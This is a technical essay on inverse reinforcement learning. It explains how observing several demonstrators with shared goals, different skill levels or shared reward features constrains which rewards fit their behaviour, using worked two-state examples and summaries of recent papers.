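| 0.5 (true) | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.69 |

All three estimates fit both people's behaviour perfectly, so the observer can't tell from the data that the assumption is wrong. Adding more people doesn't solve the problem here if their discount factors are also unknown. If a third person shares the reward, their log-odds exceed Ben's by the same amount in both states, so they add only one new number and one new unknown, their own discount factor. At most, the observer can rule out rewards that would require someone's discount factor to be outside the range from 0 to 1. Larger environments provide more numbers per person, which may help determine the discount factors, but the rank condition doesn't guarantee it.

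Assuming everyone is equally patient causes the opposite problem. Two soft-optimal people with the same reward, environment, λ and discount factor must behave identically. Ann and Ben don't, so an observer who assumed they were equally patient would find no reward that fits both, and might wrongly conclude that they want different things.

### More people or fewer features

The analyst can restrict the reward to a weighted sum of a few known features instead of finding more people. Rolland and colleagues extend their theorem to this case. With d features, the unknowns are the d weights and the 2|S| values, and further equations require the reward to match the weighted sum. If some combination of the features is constant across all states and actions, a rank of 2|S| + d − 1 is required, and it determines the reward up to an additive constant. Otherwise, a rank of 2|S| + d determines the reward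 exactly.

They applied this to the investing firm. Its true reward was output plus the capital remaining after depreciation, minus investment, so the weights on these three features were 1, 1 and −1. Once the observer knew the features, the rank was 803, which equals the required 2 · 400 + 3. The same two firms that had left 248 numbers undetermined now determined the reward completely. The reward could no longer include a bonus for high productivity, for example, because no combination of the three features can produce one.

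The restriction therefore helped far more than the variety did, but it worked because the analyst had the right features. Suppose an analyst of the two-state world assumes that only moving between states affects the reward, with one feature for entering state 2 and another for leaving it. Ann's behaviour then gives a weight of 1 for entering and −2 for leaving. This answer is unique and fits her behaviour perfectly, but it is wrong because her reward comes from staying in state 2.

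Ben's behaviour would expose the mistake. With these weights he should go from state 1 with probability 0.73, but he does so half the time. Even when restricting the reward gives a unique answer from one person's behaviour, a second person can still show that the restriction is false. Analysts who rely on features therefore have good reason to look for people in different circumstances too.

### Why the goal must be the same

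All of these results assume that one reward explains everyone's behaviour. Differences in circumstances help because the goal stays fixed while the behaviour changes, so the observer can attribute the change to the circumstances. If people's goals also differ, the observer cannot tell which part of the change comes from their goals and which from their circumstances.

Sometimes we can tell from the data that people have different goals, because no single reward fits everyone's behaviour. This will usually happen when there are more equations than unknowns.

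But people don't always share a goal. Suppose Ben ignores the future, but his tastes differ from Ann's in a way that makes him behave exactly as she does. An observer who believes they share a goal will infer that patience makes no difference to behaviour, and therefore that both states are equally valuable to Ann. The estimated reward is then her log-probabilities, as when an analyst sets v = 0. This estimate fits both people's behaviour perfectly and satisfies the rank condition, but it is correct only for Ben. Ann's true reward was among the candidates when the observer had watched only her, and adding Ben ruled it out.

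## People with the same goal and different skill

If an expert driver and a learner are both soft-optimal and differ only in λ, the weight on randomness, then watching the learner as well as the expert adds nothing. The two share their transition probabilities and discount factor, so the behaviour of each leaves the same shaping terms undetermined. (In the two-state world, the matrix for such a pair has rank 2, and the rank condition requires 3.)

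Less skilled people become useful when the expert makes no mistakes. The expert's behaviour then sets no upper limit on the slack A(s,a), the amount by which an action falls short of the best one, for any action the expert never takes. A learner takes some of those actions, and if the observer also knows roughly how well the learner does overall, the slack of those actions can't be arbitrarily large.

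### One expert and one learner

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) works out what observing people with the same goal but less skill adds. Its example is a racing team that can watch its professionals, test drivers and juniors. The observer sees one optimal person and several imperfect ones, and is given a suboptimality bound ε for each imperfect person. The bound means that, from any starting state, that person's expected total reward is at most ε below the optimal person's.

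The shortfall is the sum of what the person's mistakes cost. Write N(s,a) for the number of times the imperfect person takes action a in state s, counting later occasions less because of discounting. The bound then becomes

Σ N(s,a) A(s,a) ≤ ε,

with one such inequality for each starting state. A(s,a) is zero for every action that the optimal person takes, and N(s,a) is zero for every action that the imperfect person never takes. The inequality therefore limits only the slacks of actions that the imperfect person takes and the optimal person doesn't.

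In the two-state world, the true loss from leaving state 2 is 1.5. Suppose a learner always leaves state 1, as the expert does, but also leaves state 2 by mistake one time in five. Starting from state 2 with γ = 0.5, the learner makes this mistake 0.364 times on average after discounting, and so loses 0.364 · 1.5 = 0.55 in total. An observer who knows only that this total is at most 0.6 can conclude that the loss from leaving state 2 is at most 0.6/0.364 = 1.65. The observer still can't put an upper limit on the loss from staying in state 1, because neither the expert nor the learner ever stays there.

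Poiani and colleagues give a simpler example with a single decision. The expert takes the first of two actions, the other person takes the second, and everything afterwards is the same for both. Suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that each candidate pair of rewards is a point in a square of area 1. The expert's choice shows that the first reward is at least as high as the second, which leaves an area of 0.5. If the other person is at most 0.1 worse off, the first reward can exceed the second by at most 0.1. This removes a triangle with two sides of 0.9, leaving an area of 0.5 − 0.9²/2 = 0.095. If the bound were 0.5 instead of 0.1, the remaining area would be 0.375.

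The most informative people are therefore those who do nearly as well as the expert in a different way. A junior driver who takes another line through a bend and loses a tenth of a second shows that this line is at most a tenth of a second slower. A junior who copies the professional's line exactly adds nothing, whatever bound the observer attaches to them. Very poor drivers add little because their bounds are loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, nobody can fall short by more than 1/(1 − γ), so a bound of that size excludes no reward functions.

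The bounds limit only the slacks. However many learners the observer watches, determining v still takes people in different circumstances.

### Rare mistakes are hard to measure

Poiani and colleagues also asked how much data the observer needs. In their model, the observer can pick any state and action, see a sample of what happens next, and see what each person would do in that state. Estimating the feasible set to a given accuracy takes at least as many samples as with the expert alone. When the bounds are tight, a second lower limit on the number of samples also applies, and it rises as the probability of the imperfect people's actions falls.

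The difficulty arises because the limit on the loss from each mistake is ε divided by the frequency of the mistake, so a small error in a small frequency has a large effect. In the two-state world, suppose the learner leaves state 2 by mistake only 2 times in 100. They then lose about 0.059, and a bound of 0.06 limits the loss from each mistake to 1.5, which is almost exactly right. But if the mistake appears only once in a sample of 100, the observer calculates a limit of 3.0.

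Poiani and colleagues prove that when the bounds are small compared with these probabilities, sampling all states and actions equally often is as good as any method, up to constants and logarithmic factors. They describe the extra data as unavoidable for getting the smaller set, but an observer with too little data about the learners can ignore them and keep the larger set that the expert's behaviour gives.

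### When nobody is optimal

Often there is no flawless expert to watch, or no way to tell who it is. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, therefore drop the expert and rely on the bounds alone. They describe each person by an occupancy measure d(s,a), the share of (discounted) time that the person spends taking action a in state s. The person's average reward is the sum of r(s,a) d(s,a) over all states and actions. A reward is compatible with a person if no other policy would earn more than ε above this average. For each alternative policy with occupancy d', this means

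Σ r(s,a) (d'(s,a) − d(s,a)) ≤ ε,

which is linear in r. The joint feasible set contains the rewards that satisfy these inequalities for every person.

The bound is meaningful only if the rewards have a fixed scale, because halving all the rewards also halves everybody's shortfall. Kim and colleagues therefore require the rewards to be non-negative and to add up to 1 over all states and actions.

A reward has to pass every person's test, so adding a person can never enlarge the joint set. If the new person has the same occupancy measure and the same bound as someone already in the data, the test is the same and removes nothing. (A duplicate with a lower bound can remove candidates, because it tightens the old test.) Adding a person also removes nothing if their occupancy measure is a weighted average of those already in the data and their bound is the same average of the corresponding bounds.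 Their shortfall under any reward is then the same average of the others' shortfalls, so any reward that passes the others' tests also passes theirs. A group can therefore contain many different people and still be no more informative than its few most extreme members.

A newcomer shrinks the set if and only if some reward in it would give them a shortfall greater than their bound. Kim and colleagues also give a sufficient condition that is easier to check. It uses a reward that is the same for everything anyone has done so far and zero for everything else. All the earlier people are optimal under this reward, so it is always in the set. A newcomer who spends a share α of their time on things nobody did before falls short by α/n, where n is the number of state–action pairs in the earlier data. If their bound is below α/n, this reward is ruled out. With 400 pairs in the data and a newcomer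 who spends a fifth of their time on new ones, the bound has to be below 0.0005. This is less strict than it sounds, because the average reward is also tiny on this scale.

### How close the set gets to the truth

The set of candidate rewards can keep shrinking without getting close to anything useful. Kim and colleagues measure success by how far the truly optimal policy, which nobody has demonstrated, falls short under the worst reward still in the set. If the shortfall is zero, every remaining reward makes that policy optimal. The observer then knows at least as much as if they had watched an optimal person, though shaping and the other ambiguities of that case remain.

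Their first bound on this gap shows, unsurprisingly, that nearly optimal people lead to nearly correct rewards. For any weighted average of the demonstrators, the gap is at most the distance between the average's occupancy measure and the optimal one (adding up the differences over all states and actions), plus the average of the demonstrators' ε. For example, someone who spends 5 per cent of their time differently from the optimal policy is at a distance of 0.1. If their ε is 0.02, the gap is at most 0.12.

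The second bound doesn't require anyone to be nearly optimal. A reward is wrong if the truly optimal policy falls short by more than δ under it. For a given wrong reward, suppose some demonstrator's shortfall under a correct reward is within δ of their bound, ε, and the optimal policy leads that demonstrator by more under the wrong reward than under the correct one. The demonstrator's shortfall under the wrong reward is the sum of the optimal policy's own shortfall, which is more than δ; the increase in its lead, which is positive; and the demonstrator's shortfall under the correct reward, which is at least ε − δ. This sum exceeds ε, so the demonstrator's bound excludes the wrong reward. If every wrong reward can be excluded this way, the gap is at most δ. Finitely many people are enough if the condition also holds for rewards under which the optimal policy's shortfall is exactly δ.

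Kim and colleagues describe this condition as sufficient coverage, but a group of people can know everything between them and still not meet it. For example, two drivers might pass the same two junctions equally often. One takes the correct turning at the first junction and the wrong one at the second, and the other does the reverse. Together they demonstrate every correct turning. But because they disagree at both junctions and have the same bound, exchanging "correct" and "wrong" at both junctions only swaps the two drivers. If the true reward is in the set, so is its opposite. The observer knows that each driver is wrong half the time but can't tell at which junction.

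### Where other methods go wrong

A more common approach is to fit a single reward to everyone's behaviour at once. The maximum-entropy version treats each person as soft-optimal, with a smaller λ for people with a lower ε. Kim and colleagues show that this can fail badly even when their first bound guarantees an arbitrarily small gap.

In their example, demonstrators choose between two actions. One good demonstrator nearly always takes the better action, and many bad ones always take the worse action. The bad demonstrators have an ε of 1, so their bounds exclude no reward functions. If the good one errs 5 per cent of the time and has an ε of 0.05, the worse action's reward can exceed the better action's by at most 0.053 in any feasible reward function. The maximum-entropy method, however, treats each bad demonstrator's choices as weak evidence for the worse action, so enough bad demonstrators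 can outweigh the good one. Even if the method assigns the good demonstrator a λ one fifth of the others', twelve bad demonstrators are enough to put the worse action ahead by more than 0.5.

Ranking methods use comparisons between demonstrators, and can fail even when every comparison is correct. Kim and colleagues give an example with three actions. A perfect demonstrator always takes the best action, two mediocre ones almost always take the second, and a bad one always takes the third. The comparisons rank each of the other three demonstrators above the bad one. Rewards have to add up to 1, and rewarding the second action explains two of the three comparisons, so the method gives that action the whole reward and the best action nothing. The perfect demonstrator's bound of zero would have ruled out this answer.

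These examples show that even a thousand bad demonstrators with loose bounds leave the intersection unchanged, though they can determine the result of a method that adds up evidence. They don't show that intersecting sets is better in general. In the first example, somebody who always takes the worse action isn't soft-optimal for any λ, so the maximum-entropy method starts from a false model, whereas the intersection method starts from correct bounds. In the second, the ranking method has no comparison between the perfect demonstrator and the mediocre ones, and adding one would be enough to make it favour the best action.

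### Portals and arithmetic

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a grid of 400 squares with the goal in one corner and 20 portals, each moving the demonstrator from an entrance to a distant exit. An optimal demonstrator knows the correct action at every entrance, while the imperfect ones know it at some entrances and otherwise walk to the goal as if there were no portals. In one version, the first demonstrator knew one portal, the second knew two, and so on up to all 20. In the other, each demonstrator knew a single, different portal. Every demonstrator had an ε of 0.1 and supplied 100 paths of 40 steps. The table gives the average shortfall, over 20 random maps, of the policy that is optimal under the inferred reward.

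| | Intersection, 1 person | Intersection, 20 people | Maximum entropy, 1 person | Maximum entropy, 20 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each new person knows one more portal | 0.428 | 0.002 | 0.594 | 0.330 |
| Each person knows one different portal | 0.389 | 0.043 | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Nobody in the second row was very good at the task, but when twenty people had different knowledge, the policy that was optimal for the reward inferred from their behaviour was close to optimal for the true reward.

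It is less clear that the shrinking set explains the improvement. The simple condition for strict shrinkage can't hold at an ε of 0.1 once the data contain ten state–action pairs, and a single walk across the grid can contain more than that. The set may still have shrunk, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the method also picks one reward from the set, under which the average demonstrator outperforms a reference policy by the largest margin. The analyst believes this reference policy to be much worse than the demonstrators. Adding people changes the average, and could improve the choice of reward even if the set stayed the same.

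The reference policy matters even more in their second experiment, which used a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The task was to answer arithmetic questions by calling up to five tools (add, subtract, multiply, divide and power) in the right order. The demonstrators were five artificial specialists, each of which named its own tool when that was the correct one and otherwise wrote "unknown". Kim and colleagues then measured how often the trained model scored a perfect answer above one with a single wrong tool. The rate was 63.7 per cent with one specialist and 75.2 per cent with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

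In this experiment, the reference answers had "unknown" in place of every tool. On any line of an answer, one specialist in five gives the correct tool and four write "unknown". Subtracting the reference leaves a fifth of a point in favour of the correct tool and a fifth of a point against "unknown". The reference therefore identifies which of the two answers is the mistake, which the observer at the two junctions didn't know. The maximum-entropy method had no such information, and most of its input was "unknown". The experiment is good evidence that specialists can replace an expert if the analyst knows what a failed answer looks like. It is weaker evidence for the bounds alone, and neither experiment involved real people.

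### Choosing one reward from the set

Observing more people can't rule out some useless reward functions. Under a constant reward, for example, every behaviour is optimal, so each person's shortfall is zero and satisfies any upper limit.

Poiani and colleagues show that their result also holds for people who are at least ε worse than the expert, and this lower limit excludes the constant reward for any positive ε. If the observer knows that someone is exactly ε worse from every state, and both people act deterministically but never choose the same action in the same state, then each of that person's mistakes reduces the return by exactly ε(1 − γ). Several such people could determine every slack. But this kind of knowledge is very fragile, because no reward fits if someone said to be exactly ε worse from every state agrees with the expert in even one.

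Kim and colleagues suggest using comparisons with known margins. If one person does better than a second by at least 0.1, and the second does better than a third by at least 0.2, any reward function that fits these comparisons must score the first person's policy at least 0.3 above the third's. They also suggest penalizing actions that nobody took.

Many rewards usually still fit the behaviour, so the analyst has to choose one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, recommend the centroid, the average of all the rewards in a bounded part of the set that fits. The choice of part matters because giving equal weight to all rewards between −1 and 1 makes some policies more likely than others before anyone has acted. They correct this by limiting the values and advantages that a reward produces, then derive simple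 formulas for the centroid of one person's set. For a strict maximiser who always takes the same action in a given state, the centroid is 1 for that action in each visited state and 0 for the others. For a soft-optimal person, it is log π(a|s), up to scale, which is the reward that results from setting v = 0. Averaging the rewards that fit one person's behaviour therefore gives back that behaviour.

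Observing more people can change the average over the rewards that fit their behaviour. In the example with a single decision, the first action leads by 0.33 on average over the rewards that the expert's choice allows. The second person's behaviour limits the lead to at most 0.1, which lowers the average to 0.05.

A more cautious analyst can prepare for the worst case, as Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They choose the answer whose largest possible error is smallest, and use that error to measure how uninformative the data are for the question. If the question is how far ahead the first action is, the best answer from the expert's behaviour alone is 0.5, which could be wrong by up to 0.5. When the second person's behaviour is included, the best answer is 0.05, which could be wrong by up to 0.05.

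### Who can supply the bound

All of this depends on ε. If ε is too high, the set is larger than necessary but still contains the true reward, whereas an ε that is too low may exclude it. Suppose the learner who leaves state 2 one time in five has a true shortfall of 0.55, but an observer declares a bound of 0.1. The observer will conclude that leaving state 2 loses at most 0.275, when it actually loses 1.5. The observer can't detect this error from the data, because the constant reward always fits and so the set is never empty.

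The shortfall is measured in the true reward, which the observer is trying to infer. A racing team could estimate the shortfall from lap times, but a team that is sure only lap time matters doesn't need to infer a reward. Bounds on the shortfall are easiest to justify when an outside measure, such as exam results, a chess rating or an instructor's judgement, tracks the goal without defining it. Even then, someone has to convert the measure into units of reward.

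When no such measure exists, Kim and colleagues tune ε by starting with a large value and gradually lowering it, while checking the model's performance on held-out data and how badly it violates the constraints. They acknowledge that this is a rule of thumb and that better methods are needed.

Another option is to estimate skill from the behaviour itself, as Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024) do in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, without prior knowledge of who is skilled. Their method allows for a bias in each person's reward as well as randomness in their actions, whereas an earlier method treated demonstrators as noisy versions of an expert. Kim and colleagues' example of twelve bad demonstrators doesn't directly apply to this method, because there the analyst fixes each person's λ in advance. But estimating skill requires a model of how people choose,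 which the declared bounds were meant to avoid. The estimates of who is skilled and what everyone wants also depend on each other.

### Imperfect people and people with other goals

The inequalities depend only on how well a person's behaviour serves the common reward, whatever the reason for any shortfall. So a study of how commuters value time can include a driver who takes the coast road for the view. If the detour adds ten minutes, the driver counts as ten minutes worse than optimal, and the result is valid as long as the bound is. The driver may even be useful, since few people who want only to save time will take the coast road.

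But the result describes the commuters' reward, not the driver's. Someone has to decide whose goal counts as the common one before measuring how far others fall short of it. Kim and colleagues give human raters of language models as an example of imperfect demonstrators. Some raters are careless, but others disagree because they want something different, and using a bound means treating both as a lack of skill.

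The mistake is worst when the observer assumes that everyone is competent. Suppose one person always takes the first of two actions, another always takes the second, and the observer gives both an ε of 0.05. Only rewards in which the two actions differ by at most 0.05 fit both people, so the observer concludes that the choice hardly matters. If both people actually have strong preferences, those rewards are wrong for both.

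## People with different goals built from the same features

An observer who treats a difference in goals as a difference in skill gets somebody's reward wrong. The usual alternative is to assume shared features and personal weights. Person i's reward is then

r_i(s,a) = w_i1 φ_1(s,a) + w_i2 φ_2(s,a) + … + w_iJ φ_J(s,a),

where the J features φ are the same for everyone and the weights w belong to that person.

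If the analyst knows the features, they only have to infer J weights per person, and one or two people's behaviour may be enough to do so, as with the investing firm that Rolland and colleagues studied. Usually the analyst has to infer the features too. Variety in people's goals should help, since scenery is easier to identify as a feature from the behaviour of a traveller who cares mainly about it than from the behaviour of people in a hurry.

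An older approach, described in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf, 2011), connects people through a prior instead of shared features. The prior expresses how closely related the analyst expects different people's goals or policies to be. The method learns from several experts at once and still distinguishes their goals. But where the data are ambiguous, the result depends on the analyst's expectations, while shared features might allow evidence from other people to resolve the ambiguity.

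### Learning features and weights together

In *PsiPhi-Learning*, Filos, Lyle and colleagues (2021) infer features and weights jointly from behaviour. Their example is a self-driving car that observes other drivers whose destinations and tastes are unknown. The data contain states, actions and a label showing who acted, but no rewards.

The method uses successor features, written Ψ_i(s,a), which are the discounted totals of each feature that person i can expect after taking action a in state s and then acting as usual. Multiplying each total by the person's weight for that feature and adding the results gives the total reward they expect from the action. The method assumes that people choose actions with higher expected reward more often, following the same exponential formula as soft-optimal choice, except that the expected reward leaves out the bonus for randomness.

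Learning alternates between two steps. One step adjusts each person's Ψ_i and w_i until they predict that person's actions. The other looks for a single set of features that agrees with everybody's totals, using the fact that a total now, minus the discounted total one step later, must equal the feature collected in between:

φ(s,a) = Ψ_i(s,a) − γ Ψ_i(s',a').

A penalty on large weights pushes each person towards caring about only a few features.

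Filos and colleagues prove that if both steps succeed perfectly, the reward recovered for each person equals their true reward up to scale, plus potential shaping. They prove this for one person at a time. A person's totals can be inferred from their actions only up to an unknown number F_i(s) for each state, and subtracting consecutive totals turns this into the shaping term F_i(s) − γF_i(s'). The same argument applies to every demonstrator. The guarantee is therefore the same whether a person is observed alone or with fifty others, although the proof doesn't rule out that the others help.

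Their experiments can't settle this either. They trained a learner on the inferred rewards and tested it in the environment that had produced the demonstrations, where a reward with the wrong shaping leads to the same optimal behaviour as the right one. They measured its score under the true rewards, with 1 as the score of a learner trained on those rewards. It scored 0.92 in a simulated roundabout, 0.77 in a grid with coloured coins and 0.35 in a fruit-collecting game. A competing method that also infers rewards scored 0.77, 0.73 and 0.31.

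In the coin grid, the first three learned features responded to red, green and yellow coins, which suggests that the method can find features meaningful to people. The result is partly due to the penalty on weights, because many mixtures of the three colours would explain the behaviour equally well.

### Three people in the two-state world

The rest of this argument, up to the discussion of multi-objective comparisons, is an original derivation from the formula for a soft-optimal person's reward, except where a source is cited.

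Ann, from the two-state world, earns 1 for staying in state 2. Cara has the same world and discount factor, 0.5, but earns 1 for leaving either state. Dan's reward is the sum of theirs. The observer sees only their behaviour, shown in the first two rows of the table.

| | Ann | Cara | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of going from state 1 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Chance of staying in state 2 | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.54 |
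| Reward for going from state 1, if staying earns 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward for going from state 2, if staying earns 0 | −2 | 1 | −1 |

The last two rows show the rewards that the observer would infer by using "stay" as the anchor action for everyone. They are right for Cara, who earns nothing for staying, but wrong for Ann and Dan, and the observer can't tell whose are right. Dan's numbers are still the sum of Ann's and Cara's, as they would be with any other anchor that was the same for everyone. The observer can therefore learn from behaviour how Dan's goal relates to the other two, but not what any of the three goals is.

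If the observer doesn't assume shared features, they can shift each person's reward by a separate shaping term, which leaves six free numbers, two per person. If two features have to explain all three rewards, Dan's shaping term must be the sum of Ann's and Cara's, so only four free numbers remain.

An observer can always explain one person's behaviour by taking their log-probabilities as the reward, but the assumption also rules out doing this for all three people here at once. For staying in state 1, the log-probabilities are −0.88 for Ann and −1.31 for Cara, which add up to −2.20 (before rounding), while Dan's is −1.44. Explaining all three sets of log-probabilities would take a third feature.

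### How many numbers sharing leaves free

The same reasoning works for S states, n people and J features. Everyone is in the same environment with the same discount factor. Suppose the observer adds a shaping term to each feature, built from any function u_j:

φ_j(s,a) + u_j(s) − γ E[u_j(s')].

Person i's reward then changes by the shaping term for v_i = w_i1 u_1 + … + w_iJ u_J, so nobody's behaviour changes. This gives S free numbers for each feature, or JS in total.

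There are no others if two conditions hold. First, the people's weights must span all the features, which takes at least J people with linearly independent weights. Second, no combination of the features can be pure shaping, because people could otherwise differ in how much they care about that combination without behaving differently.

Any other set of rewards that fits everyone's behaviour and uses J features gives each person a reward that differs from their true one by a shaping term v_i. Under the two conditions, the true rewards vary in J independent ways even if one ignores differences due to shaping. The alternative rewards must do the same, and since they have only J features, no combination of them can be pure shaping unless it is zero. If some people's weights cancel when combined in certain proportions, such as Dan minus Ann minus Cara, their true rewards cancel too. The same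 combination of their alternative rewards can then contain only shaping, so it must be zero. The shaping terms therefore cancel whenever the weights do, so each v_i is a weighted sum of the same J functions, with that person's own weights.

Here are the numbers for 10 states, 4 actions, 3 features and 50 people:

| | Formula | Free numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's rewards, inferred separately | nS | 500 |
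| Everyone's rewards, with shared features | JS | 30 |
| Any one person's reward, with or without sharing | S | 10 |

A different way of counting gives the same answer. Describing 50 people's rewards for 40 state–action pairs takes 3 · (40 + 50 − 3) = 261 numbers when three features explain them all. Behaviour determines only 30 numbers per person, and describing these for all 50 people takes 3 · (30 + 50 − 3) = 231 numbers under the same assumption, which is 30 fewer.

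The last row shows that each person's own reward is no more certain than before, despite the fall from 500 to 30. The observer can still choose the functions u_j to give any one person any shaping term that was possible before. Diversity links the ambiguities in different people's rewards but doesn't remove the ambiguity in anyone's. Watching Cara and Dan on the old road therefore doesn't help the observer forecast how Ann will behave on a new one.

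With a single feature, people differ only in how strongly they want the same thing, which affects their behaviour in the same way as a difference in λ. The count then gives S free numbers, which agrees with the earlier finding that a learner who differs from an expert only in λ adds nothing. The observer also doesn't need to know anyone's λ to use shared features, because dividing a person's reward by λ only rescales their weights.

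### Splitting a table of rewards

Under the shared-feature assumption, a table of rewards with people as columns and state–action pairs as rows is the product of a table of features and a table of weights. Several methods look for such a factorisation. Kishikawa and Arai (2021), in *Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, use a standard technique that allows no negative numbers in either factor. *Reward Matrix Decomposition for Multi-Objective Inverse Reinforcement Learning* likewise assumes that experts act on a reward and a weight for each objective.

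Factorising the table can't by itself identify which features are the real ones. A model with features "time" and "scenery" gives the same rewards as one with features "time plus scenery" and "time minus scenery", if the weights are adjusted to match. Requiring non-negative numbers excludes some of these mixtures, but generally not all. This ambiguity doesn't affect predictions of behaviour, because everyone's rewards stay the same, but it matters to anyone who wants to interpret the features as human motives.

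Shaping causes more trouble, because if an analyst infers each person's reward separately and then factorises the results, arbitrary differences in shaping can look like differences in taste. This is why the log-probabilities of Ann, Cara and Dan need three features, although their true rewards need two. Using the same anchor for everyone avoids the problem, because it changes all rewards by one linear rule and so can't create new features. For exact data from one environment, the smallest number of features that can explain everyone is the rank of the table of anchored rewards.

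In *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) study a related problem in which one agent's weights change from step to step. Their table has a column for each time step, and they look for rewards that fit the behaviour and give the table the lowest possible rank. Minimising rank directly is hard, so they minimise the sum of the table's singular values, a common substitute that computers can minimise efficiently.

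They tested this on a grid of 25 squares, with one feature for being at home, one for being at water, and weights that drifted at random over 50 steps. The method recovered both features well once they had aligned its answer with the true features to remove the ambiguity about mixtures. They then moved the agent to two new grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares, and computed how well the inferred reward predicted correct behaviour. The average log-likelihood was −1.252 with barriers and −1.244 with sticky squares, close to the true reward's −1.250 and −1.222. An earlier method for inferring changing rewards scored −1.355 and −1.278.

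This result is better than the count for several people would suggest, since the wrong shaping should have caused errors in a new grid. A probable reason is that their task has a fixed end. An agent with two steps left plans differently from one with forty left, so a single record contains variation in circumstances as well as in taste. Records from people who all face the same open-ended task lack this variation in circumstances.

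### Learning a few people's rewards by other means

Because the ambiguities in different people's rewards are tied together, knowing some of the rewards helps the observer infer the others. With J features, if the observer learns the rewards of J people whose weights are linearly independent, everyone else's reward follows. In the example with 50 people and three features, the rewards of three such people determine the other 47.

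The observer first anchors everyone's rewards in the same way and finds the combination of the three known people's anchored rewards that reproduces each other person's. For example, Ann's plus Cara's gives Dan's. The observer then applies the same combination to the three true rewards. Without shared features, knowing Ann's and Cara's rewards would not help the observer infer Dan's.

The three rewards could come from detailed interviews in which people compare stretches of behaviour of any length, since Skalse and colleagues showed that such comparisons can determine a whole reward. Questioning fifty people this way would be tedious, but three might agree to it.

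The full version of PsiPhi-learning has something similar, because the learner also acts in the environment and sees its own rewards, which have to fit the same features as everyone else's. Each known reward fixes S of the JS free numbers, as long as its weights are independent of those already known. Filos and colleagues found that after the learner had practised several tasks, it predicted other drivers' actions in unseen data about 95 per cent of the time, compared with a little over 80 per cent without its own experience. But predicting actions in the same environment doesn't require the right shaping, so the improvement may come from the extra practice rather than the known rewards.

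The observer's choice of people affects how accurately it can estimate someone else's reward. Suppose there are two features, and the two known people have weights (1, 0) and (1, 0.1). A third person's weights of (0, 1) equal ten times the second person's weights minus ten times the first's. If the observer's estimate of each known reward is off by 0.1, its estimate of the third person's reward can be off by 2. Interviewing people with very different priorities avoids this.

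### A second environment

Observing people in different environments can resolve ambiguity about their rewards that remains even when their goals vary. Suppose a second group lives in an environment with different transition probabilities or a different discount factor. Nobody belongs to both groups, and no two people need to have the same goal, but the features are the same in both environments.

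Everyone's reward is then determined up to a constant if three conditions hold:

- The weights in each group span all the features.
- The two environments satisfy the rank condition, so that only constants are shaping terms in both.
- No combination of features equals a shaping term from one environment plus a shaping term from the other.

The first group determines the features up to shaping in its own environment, and the second group does the same in its own. Each group's features may also be mixtures of the true ones, so the observer doesn't know at first which mixture in one group matches which in the other. If the two groups' answers describe the same features, then for each j

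φ_j + (shaping in environment 1) = Σ_k g_jk φ_k + (shaping in environment 2),

where the numbers g_jk describe the mixture. Moving the features to one side and the shaping to the other shows that φ_j − Σ_k g_jk φ_k is a sum of shaping terms from the two environments. By the third condition it must be zero, so the mixture contains φ_j alone, with weight 1. The shaping terms on the two sides are then equal, and by the rank condition they are constant. In the example, the 30 free numbers fall to 3, one constant for each feature.

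This relaxes the earlier requirement that everyone has the same goal, but it needs at least J people in each environment. For three features, that means six people instead of two who agree completely.

The third condition limits how many features the method can handle. Rewards for S states and K actions have SK dimensions, and the shaping terms of the two environments take up 2S − 1 of them, which leaves at most S(K − 2) + 1 for features. With 10 states and 4 actions, the limit is 21 features. With two actions per state, it is one, however many states there are, so moving a second group into another two-state, two-action world would not determine the rewards of people like Ann, Cara and Dan.

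Following the same people from one environment to the other avoids this limit. If J people with independent weights keep their goals when they move, the rank condition determines each of their rewards up to a constant, and the rewards of everyone who stayed follow from theirs. Researchers studying commuters could therefore learn a lot from a few who move to another city, provided that moving doesn't change what they want.

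When the rank condition fails, each feature is determined only up to the shaping that the two environments share. In Rolland and colleagues' example, nobody can influence an oil price with 20 levels, which would leave at least 20 free numbers per feature, or at least 60 for three features.

### Assuming too few features or too many

All of this depends on J, because no set of rewards fits everyone exactly if the analyst assumes too few features. Suppose the analyst allows only one feature for Ann, Cara and Dan and fits the anchored rewards in the earlier table by least squares. The best single feature gives Ann and Dan the same reward, 1.5 for going from state 1 and −1.5 for going from state 2, and gives Cara a reward of zero for everything.

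The fitted model predicts that Ann and Dan both leave state 1 and stay in state 2 68 per cent of the time, roughly the average for the two. It predicts that Cara chooses at random, but she actually moves 73 per cent of the time. Her taste differs most from the common pattern, so the model treats it as noise. The fit still accounts for three quarters of the squared size of the rewards, so a summary of the overall fit could easily hide the problem.

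In all three of Filos and colleagues' tests of the number of features, a model with too few couldn't express how the demonstrators' rewards differed. Having more than necessary affected performance much less, which they attribute to the penalty on weights. They chose the smallest number that worked well, which was 4 for the coin grid, 8 for motorway driving and 64 for the fruit-collecting game.

Assuming many features can make rewards harder to identify, even when performance is good. In the example with 50 people, assuming four features instead of three leaves 86 free numbers instead of 30, because the fourth feature can be pure shaping, with a different weight for each person. With 13 features, the count is back to 500, and assuming that people share features no longer restricts anything.

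It therefore seems sensible to choose the smallest number of features that fits, and with enough people and actions, that number can be determined from the data. In the 10-state example, behaviour determines 30 numbers per person, so if three features explain all 50 people, the 50-by-30 matrix of these numbers will have rank 3. In the two-state world, however, behaviour determines only two numbers per person, so two features fit any population.

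Sampling error makes the smallest number of features harder to find. In another experiment by Shehab and colleagues, an agent's reward changed five times in 50 steps, and their method looked for the fewest changes that could explain its behaviour, allowing for error in the estimated policy. It found all five changes in every run with 8 million recorded paths, but on average only 3.5 with 1 million and 1.1 with 200,000. A search for the fewest features would probably also find too few, because it would treat rarer tastes as sampling error.

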